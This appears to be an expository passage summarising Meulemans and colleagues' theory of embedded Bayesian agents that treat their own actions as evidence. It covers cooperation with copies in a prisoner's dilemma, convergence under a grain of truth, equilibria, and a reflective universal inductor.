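Meulemans and colleagues offer a more complete theory. Their agent considers hypotheses about whole universes, and each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its observations. Like the joint models in "The smallest model that loses no predictions", these hypotheses cover both agent and environment. The agent updates its beliefs after each observation and each of its own actions, so its actions can be evidence about the rest of the world.

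This matters when the world contains similar agents. Suppose two players face a single prisoner's dilemma. Each gets \$3 if both cooperate and \$1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets \$5 and the other gets nothing. An agent gives probability $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other player is an exact copy, who will make the same choice. Otherwise, it expects the other player to choose at random. If it considers itself equally likely to make either choice, its expected payoffs are

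$$\text{cooperate: } \tfrac{3}{2}(1+\alpha), \qquad \text{defect: } 3-2\alpha$$

Cooperating is better if $\alpha$ is greater than 3/7. An agent that considered only what its action causes would always defect, because its choice doesn't affect the other player. Philosophers disagree about which reasoning is right. Meulemans and colleagues choose to treat actions as evidence, partly because this allows cooperation and partly because current AI models also predict by conditioning on what has happened.

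They argue that a preference for simple hypotheses leads agents to expect similar agents, because describing one program and reusing it takes fewer bits than describing two. This favours a copy over any particular complicated alternative, but there are many alternatives, so a copy can still be unlikely. If the instruction to reuse the program takes 10 bits, for example, the copy starts with a weight of about 1 in 1,000. An agent would therefore usually need evidence of similarity before it cooperated.

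The main theorem is that the agent's predictions of itself and everything else converge to the truth if its prior contains a grain of truth about the universe, including the agent. A second assumption, called a grain of uncertainty, requires the agent to give every action a positive probability after every history. This avoids dividing by zero in the choice between \$5 and \$10. But as the agent gets better at predicting itself, its estimates for actions it never takes depend on increasingly improbable hypotheses.

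Meulemans and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, agents converge towards an equilibrium in which each acts optimally given its own beliefs, and experience does not contradict those beliefs. But any set of deterministic strategies, however bad, is such an equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, an agent convinced that any change to its routine would be a disaster will never test that belief. An agent can therefore predict accurately what will happen and still choose badly.

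They also show that, in their most general setting, an agent that treats itself as separate from the world can reach the same equilibria. But to cooperate with its copy, this agent has to falsely believe that its choice causes the copy's choice. The embedded agent can cooperate without this belief.

Meulemans and colleagues use either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor, to satisfy the grain-of-truth assumption for a wide range of universes. The inductor is a predictor that averages over programs that can query the predictor itself, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that it exists. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish. But all agents that use it must share the same prior, and they can query it only a limited number of times before each action.

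With the new predictor, agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, though they can increase that number over time. They also predict their own later behaviour. If an agent looks one step ahead and learns to expect that it will keep doing so, it in effect plans two steps ahead, and then further. An additional condition would ensure that this leads to optimal planning, but that condition fails for priors like Solomonoff's, so the agents need planning horizons that grow without limit. The agents are still unbounded despite the limit on questions, because they can do unlimited computation and the predictor is not computable.
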